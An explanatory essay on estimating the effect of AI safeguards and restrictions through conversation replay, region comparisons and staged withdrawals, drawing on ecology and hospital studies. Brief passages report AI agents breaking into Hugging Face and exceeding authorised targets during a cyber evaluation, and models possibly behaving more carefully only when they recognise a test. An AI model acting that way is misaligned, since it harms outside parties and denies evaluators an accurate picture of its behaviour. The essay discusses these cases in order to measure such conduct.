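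Their results show that hard prompts can be misleading. In 13 instances, the real rate of one type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and OpenAI's hard prompts predicted seven. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, while failures on the hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. The comparison is a little unfair to the hard prompts because three of their six misses concerned extremism, where no version failed on any prompt, so the test could not register a change.

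In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts made by replaying conversations were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst GPT-5.4 forecast was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect copy of the live system would reproduce the real rates, so any gap beyond chance must come from the test set-up. They found that the set-up caused most of the largest errors.

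Any evaluator can run the same check by replaying the current system with its safeguard on and comparing the result with the live record. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) goes further and compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that faults in the set-up tend to cancel out. Only two kinds of disallowed output changed significantly. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient 10% significance threshold and did not adjust for testing many categories, so chance could plausibly explain one of these two changes.

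### How a replay differs from real use

Users adapt to safeguards, and prompts recorded after a safeguard was installed reflect that adaptation. Suppose a company has prompts only from after it installed a filter against fake nude images. People who used to ask plainly may have left, and those who remain may use coded wording that gets past the filter. Replaying these prompts would make the filter look nearly useless. Prompts from before the filter would overstate its effect, because they would include plain requests that users could easily have reworded after a refusal. If both sets survive, replaying both gives a rough range for the filter's effect.

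Williams and colleagues found that the change in users' prompts between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. But those two models offered users similar things, and they warn against applying the result to sudden changes in what a system can do. A restriction may change users' prompts much more than a routine upgrade does.

Conversations also diverge. If the safeguarded version refuses a request that the old version granted, the user's next recorded message no longer makes sense as a response. Williams and colleagues therefore replay only one reply. They report that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments, but the effect of a safeguard can depend heavily on the length of the conversation. Anthropic tested how often successive Claude models responded appropriately on suicide and self-harm:

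| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 1.4 points |
| Conversation of several turns | 56% | 86% | 30 points |
| Continuing a real conversation begun by an older model | 36% | 91% | 55 points |

An evaluator who used only single messages would conclude that the newer model was barely better. The third test has a different problem, because the newer model has to continue from replies it might never have written. Anthropic says this test measures whether a model can recover from an older model's mistakes, not how likely it is to respond well from the start.

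Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9–100% of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it. The risk is greatest for safeguards that work through training. If the newer version is more careful only when it recognises a test, the comparison will show an improvement that does not occur in real use.

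### Keeping the old version

This method works only if someone has kept the old model along with its standing instructions, filters, tools and settings. Old published scores are a poor substitute because measurement methods change. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report warns that readers should generally not compare its scores with earlier ones because OpenAI's graders, policies and test sets evolve. OpenAI also tests the latest versions of its older models, which may include fixes made since launch. Changes to the replay procedure also stopped OpenAI from fairly checking its forecasts for GPT-5.5.

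A preserved model can provide a baseline for a danger that nobody had thought to test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Because this compares two different models, it can't be used to estimate the effect of those safeguards. OpenAI cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

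Outside evaluators usually have neither the old systems nor the private conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. That is better than guessing, but not by enough to settle whether a modest safeguard worked. A regulator could instead require the company to preserve both versions and run them on prompts the regulator has sampled.

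### From answers to harm

Even a perfect replay measures only what a system writes, while a safeguard is usually meant to change what happens to people. In the invented example, the safeguard prevented 65 harmful answers and allowed 15 new ones. Some of the 65 users might have ignored the harmful answer, and others might have got the same information from a rival chatbot after a refusal. Measuring harm to users requires records from outside the system, and treating the answers as the harm itself is a failure of construct validity.

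The method also cannot evaluate a restriction on who has access. If a company bars users under 18 but does not change the model, the same prompt will get the same answer before and after the rule, apart from random variation. The replay would show no effect even if the rule kept out every child. The paywall on Grok's image generator and Italy's ban on ChatGPT pose the same problem, because both changed who could send a prompt.

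When a safeguard is meant to work by changing the system's answers, a re-run that finds no effect is often more informative than one that finds an effect. If realistic prompts produce as many harmful answers with the safeguard as without it, the safeguard probably prevented little harm, unless its presence discouraged people from asking. If the safeguard halves the number of harmful answers, the evaluator still has to find out whether fewer people came to harm.

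## Comparing with people or places outside the restriction

Age limits and regional bans restrict who may use a system, and re-running the system cannot show their effect, so evaluators have to compare people. If no useful records survive from before the rule, they can only compare people now under it with people now outside it. In the invented example, the restricted region now has 7 incidents per 10,000 sessions and the comparison region has 8. Nobody knows the gap between the regions before the rule, but an evaluator can often work out how large it might have been.

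### Setting limits on the starting gap

The effect is the present difference between the regions, −1, minus the starting gap. Suppose the evaluator has good reason to think that the restricted region began between 0 and 4 incidents above the comparison region. If the parallel trends assumption holds, the effect lies between −1 and −5. Every value in that range is a reduction, so the evaluator can conclude that the restriction reduced harm, though not by exactly how much.

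The limits of 0 and 4 on the starting gap need evidence. Complaints might support the lower limit. If the government acted because its police were receiving more complaints about the system than police next door, the region probably did not start below its neighbour, provided people in both places were about equally willing to complain. Rates in other regions could support the upper limit. Suppose six regions without the restriction, including the comparison region, now have rates of 7, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 11. No two of them differ by more than 4, so a larger starting gap would have been unusual, but still possible, because a region that restricts an AI system may be unusual to begin with.

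An evaluator who has already seen the later figures can easily find arguments for a range that gives a clear answer, so it is better for someone who has not seen them to set the range.

It also helps to calculate the starting gap that would make the effect zero. Here that gap is −1, meaning the restricted region started 1 incident below its neighbour. If it started anywhere above that, the restriction reduced harm. People who disagree about the restriction can then focus on whether the region could have started even lower, as one with cautious politicians and few early users of AI might have.

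Other errors widen the range. If sampling error could move the present difference by 0.5 either way, the effect lies between −0.5 and −5.5. If the difference between the regions might also have changed by 1 in either direction without the restriction, the range becomes +0.5 to −6.5, and the evaluator can no longer rule out an increase in harm.

### One restricted region and several others

Underwood developed the asymmetrical design, which compares one affected site with several unaffected ones, for studies with a baseline. In 1997 the marine ecologist Tim Glasby adapted it for studies that begin after the disturbance, using the animals and plants that grow on marinas.

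The six unrestricted regions have an average rate of 9 and a standard deviation of 1.41. To see whether the restricted region's 7 stands out, the evaluator calculates where a seventh unrestricted region would probably fall:

9 ± 2.57 × 1.41 × √(1 + 1/6) ≈ 9 ± 3.9

The 2.57 is the standard multiplier for a 95% range when there are six regions. An ordinary region could have a rate anywhere from 5.1 to 12.9, so a rate of 7 is unremarkable. An evaluator with only one comparison region could not have calculated this range.

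Adding more regions helps only up to a point. With fifty unrestricted regions and the same spread, the range would be 9 ± 2.9, and 7 would still fall inside it. Even a region outside the range may have been outside it before the restriction. If earlier figures exist, analysts can apply the same test to each region's change instead of its level. Changes often vary less because subtracting the earlier figure removes lasting differences between regions.

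### Finding a fairer comparison

Evaluators can also try to make the starting gap smaller by matching the groups on whatever else affects the harm. Suppose the evaluator finds that users under 25 suffer more incidents in both regions, and that the restricted region has more of them:

| | Restricted region | Comparison region |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions by users under 25 | 50% | 20% |
| Incidents per 10,000 sessions, under 25 | 10 | 16 |
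| Incidents per 10,000 sessions, 25 and over | 4 | 6 |
| Incidents per 10,000 sessions, all ages | 7 | 8 |

If half of the comparison region's sessions came from users under 25, its overall rate would be 11, and the difference between the regions would be −4 instead of −1.

This adjustment can go wrong if the restriction changed the mix of users. For example, older people might have left because they disliked the new identity checks. The restriction would then be partly responsible for the high share of young users, and adjusting for that share would hide part of the restriction's effect on the overall rate. Evaluators should match on characteristics that the restriction cannot have changed, such as the age mix of the population.

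When a restriction reaches everyone to some degree, an evaluator can look for a gradient, in which harm changes steadily with exposure to the restriction. For example, providers might check the ages of all users in one region, half in another and a tenth in a third. If harm is steadily lower where checks are more common, and this holds across many regions, one odd region cannot explain the pattern. But providers may check most thoroughly where harm is worst, which would hide the benefit, or where users are most cooperative, which would exaggerate it.

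Another check uses an outcome that the restriction should not affect. Suppose a region that restricts voice cloning has 12.5% less phone fraud than its neighbour. If it also has 12.5% less fraud with stolen bank cards, the region probably has less fraud overall, or victims who report less of it. If card fraud is equally common in both regions, the restriction is a more likely explanation for the difference in phone fraud. The check fails if the restriction pushes criminals from phone calls to stolen cards, because it then affects both outcomes.

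### Studying an oil spill afterwards

Ecologists used several of these methods after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 41 million litres of crude oil. The oil covered some beaches and missed others nearby, so researchers could compare them, but nobody had chosen at random which beaches were oiled.

The ecologists John Wiens and Keith Parker, who worked on the spill, described designs for such accidents in 1995. These are the main ones that need no earlier data:

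| Design | What researchers compare | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Impact and reference | Average of affected and unaffected sites | Natural conditions are the same on average |
| Matched pairs | Each affected site with a similar unaffected one | The pairs are alike in everything else that matters |
| Gradient | Sites with different amounts of oil | Other influences do not rise or fall with the amount of oil |
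| Level by time | The gap between affected and unaffected sites over several years | The gap would have stayed constant without the accident |
| Trend by time | The slope of the gradient over several years | The slope would have stayed constant without the accident |

Researchers can use the last two designs to test for recovery without assuming that the sites were ever equal. Suppose an unoiled shore has 100 ducks in each of the three summers after a spill, while an oiled shore has 40, then 55, then 70. If the ratio between the shores would otherwise have stayed the same, the oiled shore is recovering. Recovery is complete once the ratio settles, even if it settles at 80 to 100, because the oiled shore may always have had fewer ducks.

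This test detects only harm that changes over time. If the oil permanently halved the number of ducks, the ratio would be constant from the first survey and the test would not reveal the damage. A decline on the unoiled shore can also look like a recovery on the oiled one.

Providers take time to enforce an AI restriction, so an evaluator would usually look for a gap between regions that opens rather than one that closes. If the restricted region has 2 more incidents than the comparison region in the first week, when hardly anyone is enforcing the rule, and 1 fewer six months later, the estimated effect is −3. The first week serves as a makeshift baseline, but a poor one if people changed their behaviour as soon as they heard about the rule.

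### Did the seabirds recover?

Researchers in Prince William Sound also had earlier bird counts, which the US Fish and Wildlife Service made in 1984 and 1985 because it was concerned about oil development. Two groups compared those counts with later ones.

In *Effects of the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill on Birds*, Murphy, Day and colleagues (1997) scored the oiling of ten bays on a scale from 0 to 400, but then divided them into six with moderate or heavy oil and four with little or none, which discarded much of the information in the scores. Glaucous-winged gulls were 248% more common across all ten bays in 1990 than before the spill, but the increase in oiled bays was only about 13% larger than in unoiled ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Without the unoiled bays for comparison, researchers might have concluded that the spill was good for gulls.

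*Nine Years After the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Irons, Kendall and colleagues, 2000) covered many more sites over a longer period. Each site was a transect, a stretch of shoreline that observers surveyed by boat.

| | Study of ten bays | Study of transects |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 10 bays | 123 transects |
| Surveys after the spill | 1989 to 1991 | 1989 to 1998 |
| Sites counted as oiled | Moderate or heavy oil | Any oil |
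| Kinds of bird with a negative effect | 3 of 11 | 9 of 14 |
| Recovery | Signs of it in all three by 1991 | Five kinds still affected in 1998 |

The five were cormorants, goldeneyes, mergansers, murres and pigeon guillemots.

Some of the nine negative results could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues used a lenient 20% significance threshold and tested each kind of bird up to 18 times, at three geographical scales in six years. They counted a kind of bird as affected only if at least three results were significant. If the oil had no effect and the tests were independent, each kind would have about a 27% chance of at least three significant falls, so about three or four of the 14 would appear harmed. The tests overlap, so this estimate is rough, but nine is well above it.

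The pattern across species is more convincing than any single result. Seven of the nine species that dive for food showed harm, compared with one of the four that feed at the surface. Divers rest on the water and can come up through oil, so biologists had ranked them as more vulnerable years before the spill. Surface feeders are an imperfect comparison because oil can kill them too, but a general decline in birds around the oiled shores should have affected both groups.

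Wiens, Day and colleagues (2001), the same four researchers who had studied the ten bays, disagreed in *On Drawing Conclusions Nine Years After the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*. They accepted that the surveys and statistics were sound, but argued that the unoiled transects were a poor guide to what would have happened on the oiled ones without the spill. By their count, perhaps a third of the unoiled transects but none of the oiled ones were in areas affected by glaciers. If the number of birds doubled in the glacial areas as the ice changed and stayed constant everywhere else, the unoiled average would rise by a third. The oiled shores would then appear to have 25% fewer birds than expected, even if the oil had no effect.

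Irons and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of problem by matching. They kept only transects with similar bird densities before the spill and checked that the mix of shoreline types did not differ significantly between oiled and unoiled areas. Neither step rules out the glacier explanation. Two shores can have equal numbers of birds in 1984 but different population trends. The shoreline check was also weak, since it found no significant difference even though sheltered rocky shores made up 17% of the oiled transects and 31% of the unoiled ones.

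Wiens and colleagues also noted that habitat features such as seaweed cover had changed differently in oiled and unoiled areas since the spill. Those changes could be a rival explanation for differences between the areas, but the oil or the clean-up may have caused them. If so, adjusting for them could remove part of the harm the researchers were trying to measure.

More years of data from before the spill could have shown whether bird numbers on the two sets of shores used to rise and fall together, but observers had visited each of the ten bays only once in 1984 and 1985.

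The researchers also disagreed about what counts as recovery. *Marine Bird Populations*, a literature review written to help plan bird restoration after the spill, describes two common definitions. A population has recovered when it returns either to its historic size or to the size it would have had without the spill. According to the review, the second definition is better in theory but will always be hard to apply. Parker and Wiens (2005), in *Assessing Recovery Following Environmental Accidents*, argue that any judgement about recovery depends on what researchers assume about a population's natural balance.

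Irons and colleagues counted birds as recovered once the negative effect was no longer significant. By this definition, a small study tends to find recovery because it can miss effects that remain. Study length also matters. When Irons and colleagues grouped their transects into areas about the size of the ten bays, they too saw signs of recovery by 1991, but for many kinds of bird those signs had disappeared in the later surveys.

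In their reply, *Breve Respuesta a Wiens et al* (2001), Irons and his co-authors instead asked whether numbers had increased in the oiled areas since the spill. By July 2000 only black oystercatchers had increased significantly, so they concluded that one kind of bird was recovering and eight were not. Harlequin ducks were among the eight because their numbers had not changed significantly. Yet these ducks had recovered when judged against unoiled areas, since the original analysis, as Wiens and colleagues had pointed out, found no significant difference between oiled and unoiled areas for them after 1991.

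Even according to the reply, the available data could not settle the dispute. Both sides had ties to interested parties. The Fish and Wildlife Service and the council overseeing restoration after the spill paid for the transect study, and an ExxonMobil employee had assisted its critics, according to the reply.

Later work on harlequin ducks suggests each side may have been right about a different period. Daniel Esler and Samuel Iverson measured how many females survived the winter, and Newswise's *Duck Winter Survival Rates Stabilize More Than a Decade After Exxon Valdez* reports that survival had stabilised 11 to 14 years after the spill. Wiens (2007), in *Applying Ecological Risk Assessment to Environmental Accidents*, considered it highly unlikely that the oil was still affecting the ducks' population. Both findings fit with damage that lasted through much of the 1990s and then ended.

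### Age limits and Australia's under-16 rule

A rule with an eligibility cut-off creates a comparison group. An age limit of 16 treats someone aged 15 years and 11 months differently from someone aged 16 years and 1 month, although they are otherwise much alike. An evaluator can plot an outcome against age in months, fit one line below the limit and another above it, and measure the gap between the lines at 16. Children mature gradually, so maturing should not cause a sudden jump at that age. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and it can work without a baseline.

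The design works only if people cannot choose which side of the limit they are on and nothing else relevant changes at the same point. In most of Australia, for instance, teenagers can start learning to drive at 16, which might affect how they spend their time. The result also applies only to people near the limit, so a study of 15- and 16-year-olds provides little evidence about 10-year-olds.

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, is evaluating the rule and describes its plan in *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026). In November and December 2025, researchers surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each child. They plan to follow these families for two years and to link some children's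 answers to health and school records.

The eSafety Commissioner's evaluation has a baseline but no comparison group, because the rule applies nationwide. The Commissioner plans instead to compare children who adhere to the restrictions with those who do not. Adherence covers whether a child lost an account and whether the child tried to get round the rule. The Commissioner acknowledges that this comparison cannot fully rule out other explanations, and expects the evidence that the rule contributed to changes to be stronger than the evidence that it caused them.

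Children who keep their accounts may differ from those who lose them. They might be more attached to social media, have less watchful parents or look older on camera. The baseline helps because analysts can compare how much each child changed, but the comparison would still be biased if children who are becoming unhappy try harder to keep their accounts. Comparing children by whether a platform had asked them to verify their age would be somewhat fairer. Half of the children who still had accounts after three months said a platform had not yet done so. These children would make a good comparison group if platforms were working through their users in an arbitrary order, but not if they began with users who seemed youngest.

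The methodology report does not mention comparing children on either side of 16. The baseline included 16-year-olds, and the three-month survey covered 218 children who were 16 or older by then, which is a small number for this comparison. Even using all 218, the margin of error on a percentage near 50 would be about 7 points, and a cut-off study would use only those close to the age limit.

When the researchers returned in March and April 2026, children who had just turned 16 had spent nearly as long under the rule as those about to turn 16. A jump between the two groups would therefore show only effects that vanish as soon as a child can open an account again. To study effects that build up, evaluators could compare children by their age on 10 December 2025, when the rule began. Those who had already turned 16 never came under it, those a month short of 16 were under it for a month, and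 those six months short were under it for six months. If outcomes were plotted against age on that date, the effect would appear as a bend in the line at 16.

### Results after three months

The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) covers the 803 children in the follow-up who were still under 16.

| | Before the rule | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
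| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Pinterest, which the rule did not cover, in the past four weeks | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Used social media without their parent knowing (of children who used it) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the rule still had one. Some of those who kept their accounts had not been asked their age by any platform, while 37% said their account listed them as 16 or over, 18% said an age check had got their age wrong, and 7% had used a VPN. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities. The eSafety Commissioner considers it too early to judge whether the rule achieves its aims, because platforms had not yet removed enough accounts. Because the rule changed so little for most account holders,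 it is a poor test of how losing social media affects children.

The fall of 10.3 percentage points in account holding is a before-after estimate, and it could be too small. Children usually open more accounts as they get older, and these children were about four months older at the follow-up. If account holding normally rises by 12 points with each year of age (an invented figure), it would have reached 56.4% without the rule, and the effect would be −14.3 points. Some families may also have acted before the baseline survey, when 92% of the young people and 96% of the parents already knew about the rule. But the estimate could be too large if some children denied having an account because they knew they were not supposed to have one.

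The season could have affected the results for messaging and games, because the baseline survey took place near the end of the Australian school year and the follow-up took place during the next one. A comparison group of 16-year-olds could reveal seasonal changes if the seasons affected them in the same way as the restricted group.

The regulator hoped to check children's answers against data from their phones, but of the 318 children who installed the tracking software, only 127 were still taking part by the end of May. The regulator also expects about half of the remaining families to drop out at each survey, leaving between 450 and 560 pairs by the end. If the families who leave are mostly those whose children kept their accounts, the comparison between the two groups will become less reliable just as longer-term effects begin to appear.

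### When the comparison group is affected too

Displacement is the movement of a restricted activity to another place, product or tool. It can contaminate a comparison group by adding harm there. VPN users who evade a national ban can similarly add harm to another country's logs. Suppose the restricted region's rate falls from 12 to 7 incidents per 10,000 sessions, when it would have fallen to 10 without the restriction. The correct effect on that region is −3. Fraudsters who leave it add 1 incident per 10,000 sessions in the comparison region, where the rate falls from 9 to 8 instead of to 7. The BACI estimate is therefore −4, the difference between a fall of 5 and a fall of 1. If the regions have equal numbers of sessions, the restriction prevented 3 incidents per 10,000 sessions in one region and caused 1 in the other, so the net benefit is 2, half the BACI estimate.

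An evaluator could easily make this mistake with the Australian figures. Use of Snapchat, a restricted platform, fell by 3.6 percentage points, while use of Pinterest rose by 5.2. Someone who treated Pinterest as the comparison group would estimate that the rule reduced Snapchat use by 8.8 points. If some of the new Pinterest users had moved from Snapchat, the estimate would count them twice. The eSafety Commissioner warns that the increases on other platforms might be ordinary fluctuations rather than displacement. Children did not report using AI chatbots significantly more often.

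The rule may also affect 16-year-olds, even though they can keep their accounts. If their younger friends leave a platform, it may become less useful to them, and they may use it less. Comparing them with 15-year-olds would then understate the rule's effect.

In Prince William Sound, birds moving between oiled and unoiled shores could make the estimated damage too small or too large. Some birds from unoiled shores probably fed in oiled water and died, which lowered counts on the unoiled shores too and hid part of the damage. Irons and colleagues therefore considered their estimates conservative. But birds that avoid oil without dying lower the count on oiled shores and may raise it on unoiled ones. They suspected that this had happened with black-legged kittiwakes, gulls that range widely for food, because counts at the birds' breeding colonies did not suggest a fall in the population. In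 1989 the transects showed a negative effect on kittiwakes, while Murphy and colleagues found a large positive one in their ten bays.

To look for displacement, evaluators can use one comparison group close to the restriction and another far away. Fraudsters might move to the next region but are less likely to move across the country. If harm rises only in the nearby group, displacement is a plausible reason. Displaced harm is less likely to reach the distant group, but that group is also less likely to share the restricted region's trends. To avoid counting displaced harm as a benefit, evaluators can add up the harm in the restricted region and the places it most likely moved to. They then need a comparison group outside that whole area.

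## Changing the restriction to learn its effect

Evaluators who don't know how much harm differed between two regions before a restriction began can still estimate its effect if the authority still controls the restriction and is willing to change it. They first measure harm under the current restriction and use those figures as a new baseline. The authority then lifts, tightens or extends the restriction in some places and leaves it unchanged in others, and the evaluators measure harm again. This gives them the before and after figures for both groups of places that a BACI estimate needs. The authority can choose at random which places to change.

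### Lifting the restriction in some districts

Suppose the restricted region in the invented example has twenty districts. Researchers record harm in all of them for three months, and the authority then lifts the restriction in ten randomly chosen districts for another three. These are the average incidents per 10,000 sessions:

| | Restricted everywhere | Lifted in ten districts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
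| Districts where it is lifted | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| Districts still restricted | 7 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| Difference | 0 | 2.5 | +2.5 |

Lifting the restriction adds 2.5 incidents per 10,000 sessions, once the evaluator subtracts the rise of 0.5 in the districts where nothing changed.

Because the districts were chosen at random, the new baseline mainly adds precision. Suppose harm rates have a standard deviation of 3 across districts, while the changes in those rates have a standard deviation of only 1.5. The later rates alone give an estimate of 2.5 with a margin of error of 2.8, so the evaluator can't rule out zero. Using the changes instead reduces the margin to 1.4. This gain depends on districts mostly keeping their relative positions. If harm rates fluctuate a lot from one quarter to the next, subtracting the baseline rates can add noise.

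*Making Monitoring Count* (Larson, Belote and colleagues, 2013) gives similar advice to forest managers who want to learn from their own work. It adds that managers who choose the treated sites themselves cannot rebut critics who suspect cherry-picking. A company that lifted a filter only in markets it chose would face the same suspicion.

People in restricted districts may also borrow accounts from friends in districts where the restriction was lifted. If they do, lifting it may have caused some of the rise of 0.5, and the true effect is then between 2.5 and 3.

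### Why lifting a restriction may not undo it

In the full table for the two regions, which includes the baseline a real evaluator would lack, the estimated effect of imposing the restriction was −4. Lifting it raises harm by only 2.5, and the two estimates can both be correct. They also differ as proportions. The restriction originally cut harm by 34%, while the districts that still have it now have 25% less harm than those where it was lifted.

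One possible reason is that the restriction changed users' habits. People who learned to check a chatbot's medical advice while its answers were restricted may keep checking it afterwards. Another is that the users most likely to cause or suffer harm may have moved to a rival service and not come back. Conditions may also have changed, for example because the company has since replaced the underlying model with a safer one. Each of these makes the harm from lifting the restriction look smaller than the benefit of imposing it. But the harm can also look larger, because publicity about the lifting might attract people who had never thought of misusing the system, or because fraudsters may have better tools than when the restriction began.

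An authority deciding whether to keep its restriction needs to know the effect of lifting it now, so the 2.5 is more useful to it than the 4. The 4 is more useful to a government considering its first restriction. If habits formed under the restriction fade slowly, a three-month trial without it will show less harm than a three-year trial would.

### Opening closed reefs to fishing

Marine scientists ran a large experiment of this kind on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, where the authorities had closed some reefs to fishing without counting the fish first. According to *A visual survey of demersal biota in the Cairns section*, a report on part of the reef, most marine closures lacked earlier data, later monitoring and comparable open areas. *Boult Reef Replenishment Study* (Beinssen, 1990) describes an early attempt to learn from one closed reef by reopening it to fishing. Nobody knew how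 many fish it held when it closed.

Mapstone, Davies and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Line Fishing on the Great Barrier Reef*, began with a control-impact comparison of reefs closed and open to fishing. Coral trout and red throat emperor, the two main species fishers wanted, were more common, larger and older in areas closed for over a decade. The difference ranged from almost nothing around Lizard Island in the north to several-fold in the south. But the closed reefs might always have had more fish, and the small difference in the north could have meant either that few people fished the open reefs there or that poachers fished the closed ones.

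The team then changed the rules on 24 reefs, in four clusters of six along about half the length of the Great Barrier Reef. Surveys in 1995 and 1996 supplied the new baseline.

| Reefs in each cluster | Rule at the start | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Closed for 10 to 12 years | Kept them closed |
| Two | Closed for 10 to 12 years | Opened one in 1997 and the other in 1999, each for a year, then closed them again |
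| Two | Open | Encouraged heavy fishing on one in 1997 and the other in 1999, each for a year, then closed them for five years |

Fishing on the previously closed reefs reduced the two species to about the levels on nearby open reefs. Mapstone and colleagues consider this the most convincing evidence that the closures had protected fish, given that nobody had data from before the closures. If the closed reefs had just been better habitat, they would probably have kept some of their advantage. This argument is weakened by the team's decision to invite as much fishing as possible during the open year, since unusually heavy fishing could reduce even a naturally rich reef to an ordinary level.

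The team tested the opposite change by closing the open reefs. Boats can remove fish in a season, but a population needs years to rebuild, so the team would have learned little from a one-year closure about the effect of a permanent one.

Having two starting dates turned out to be useful. In March 1997, just as the first reefs opened, a cyclone about 1,000 kilometres across appeared off the coast, and a strong El Niño began soon afterwards. Catch rates rose in some places and fell in others. Bad weather also prevented the surveys planned for the weeks before the opening, but the team had surveys from the previous two years. If the team had studied only the opened reefs, with one starting date, it could not have separated the effect of fishing from that of the weather. The team postponed the second round from 1998 to 1999, partly for this reason.

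Each cluster had only one newly opened reef in any given year, so the team couldn't tell whether an odd result in one region and year came from the region, the year or that particular reef. Telling these apart would have required at least 40 reefs, which the team judged impractical.

The experiment also shows how much persuasion a deliberate change can require. Researchers proposed it in 1988 and began it nine years later. Some conservation groups objected to opening protected reefs, while some fishers objected to closing others. Australia's federal parliament had to amend the zoning plans, and an international panel reviewed the experiment before the second round. An AI company can usually change a setting much faster, but affected users, regulators and victims may object just as strongly.

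### Withdrawing a measure in steps

An authority that plans to lift its restriction everywhere can still learn from doing so. In a stepped-wedge design, it lifts the restriction in one group after another, in random order, and the groups still waiting serve as the comparison. Suppose the twenty districts form four groups of five. Lifting adds 2.5 incidents per 10,000 sessions, as before, and harm also rises by 0.5 each quarter for unrelated reasons. Rates without the restriction are in bold:

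| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | **10** | **10.5** | **11** | **11.5** |
| Second | 7 | 7.5 | **10.5** | **11** | **11.5** |
| Third | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | **11** | **11.5** |
| Fourth | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 | **11.5** |

The bold figures average 11 and the others 7.5, a difference of 3.5. That overstates the effect, because most of the unrestricted quarters come late, when harm is higher in every group. Comparing groups within the same quarter gives the correct answer of 2.5. The fifth quarter can't be used for this comparison because no restricted group is left.

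Haines, Bowles and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services*, used this design at two hospitals in Melbourne. Twelve wards offered physiotherapy, social work and similar services at weekends, although nobody had tested whether these services helped. Between February 2014 and April 2015, the team ran two trials. In the first, each hospital withdrew the service from one ward a month, in random order, until no ward had it. In the second, the hospitals introduced a redesigned service ward by ward. Sheikh (2017), in *Decommissioning care*, calls this the first published trial to remove a service incrementally and then reinstate it.

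The table shows how patients without a weekend service compared with patients who had one. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome without a weekend service | First trial: old service withdrawn | Second trial: new service introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay | 1.3 days longer (0.9 to 1.8) | 1.6 days shorter (1.1 to 2.0) |
| Patients staying longer than expected for their condition | Up 1 point (−1 to +4) | Down 2 points (−5 to −1) |
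| Patients with an adverse event, such as a fall | Up 1 point (−1 to +3) | Down 3 points (−5 to −0.4) |
| Unplanned readmissions within 28 days | Up 1 point (−1 to +3) | Down 1 point (−2 to +1) |

Stays were longer after the hospitals removed a service and also after they introduced one. These results appear to contradict each other, but we would expect both if change itself disrupts a ward. When Haines and colleagues left out the first month after each ward lost its service, the increase in the first trial fell from 1.3 days to 0.3, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.60. The hospitals had decided beforehand that they could tolerate an increase of up to one day. Only the original interval extended above that limit, so leaving out one month changed the conclusion.

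Disruption may be only part of the explanation. The two services differed, and the old one had benefited from years of adjustment. The wards without a weekend service in the first trial also went through much of the Australian winter, when medical admissions rise by about 20%. Patients without a weekend service stayed 6.3 days on average in the first trial and 5.0 in the second, although the rule was the same. The analysis allowed for changes from month to month that affected all the wards equally, but the wards had different specialities, and winter presumably affects a respiratory ward more than a plastic surgery ward.

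An evaluator of an AI restriction should therefore expect an adjustment period after each step and decide, before seeing the results, how much of it to exclude from the analysis. If lifting a filter causes a burst of harm that later subsides, the harm to people during that burst still counts as harm from lifting the filter, even if the analysis excludes those weeks.

### Switching a restriction on and off

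Some restrictions can't be varied by district or ward. For example, a company with a single public image generator may be unable to give different users different rules. It can still turn the restriction on in some weeks and off in others.

In a simple version, the company groups the weeks into pairs and tosses a coin to decide which week in each pair has the restriction. If the restriction has no effect, the unrestricted week is as likely to have more harm as the restricted one. With eight pairs, the chance that the unrestricted week would then be worse every time is 1 in 256. With four pairs it is 1 in 16, so even if the unrestricted week were worse in all four, the evidence would be weak. The coin toss also prevents the company from choosing quiet weeks to lift the restriction.

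This design suits harms that respond quickly. Turning a filter off can change what a chatbot writes within seconds, so alternate weeks may work well for counting harmful answers, though they would have been useless for coral trout. If effects carry over from one week to the next, the company needs longer periods or a gap between periods that it excludes from the analysis.

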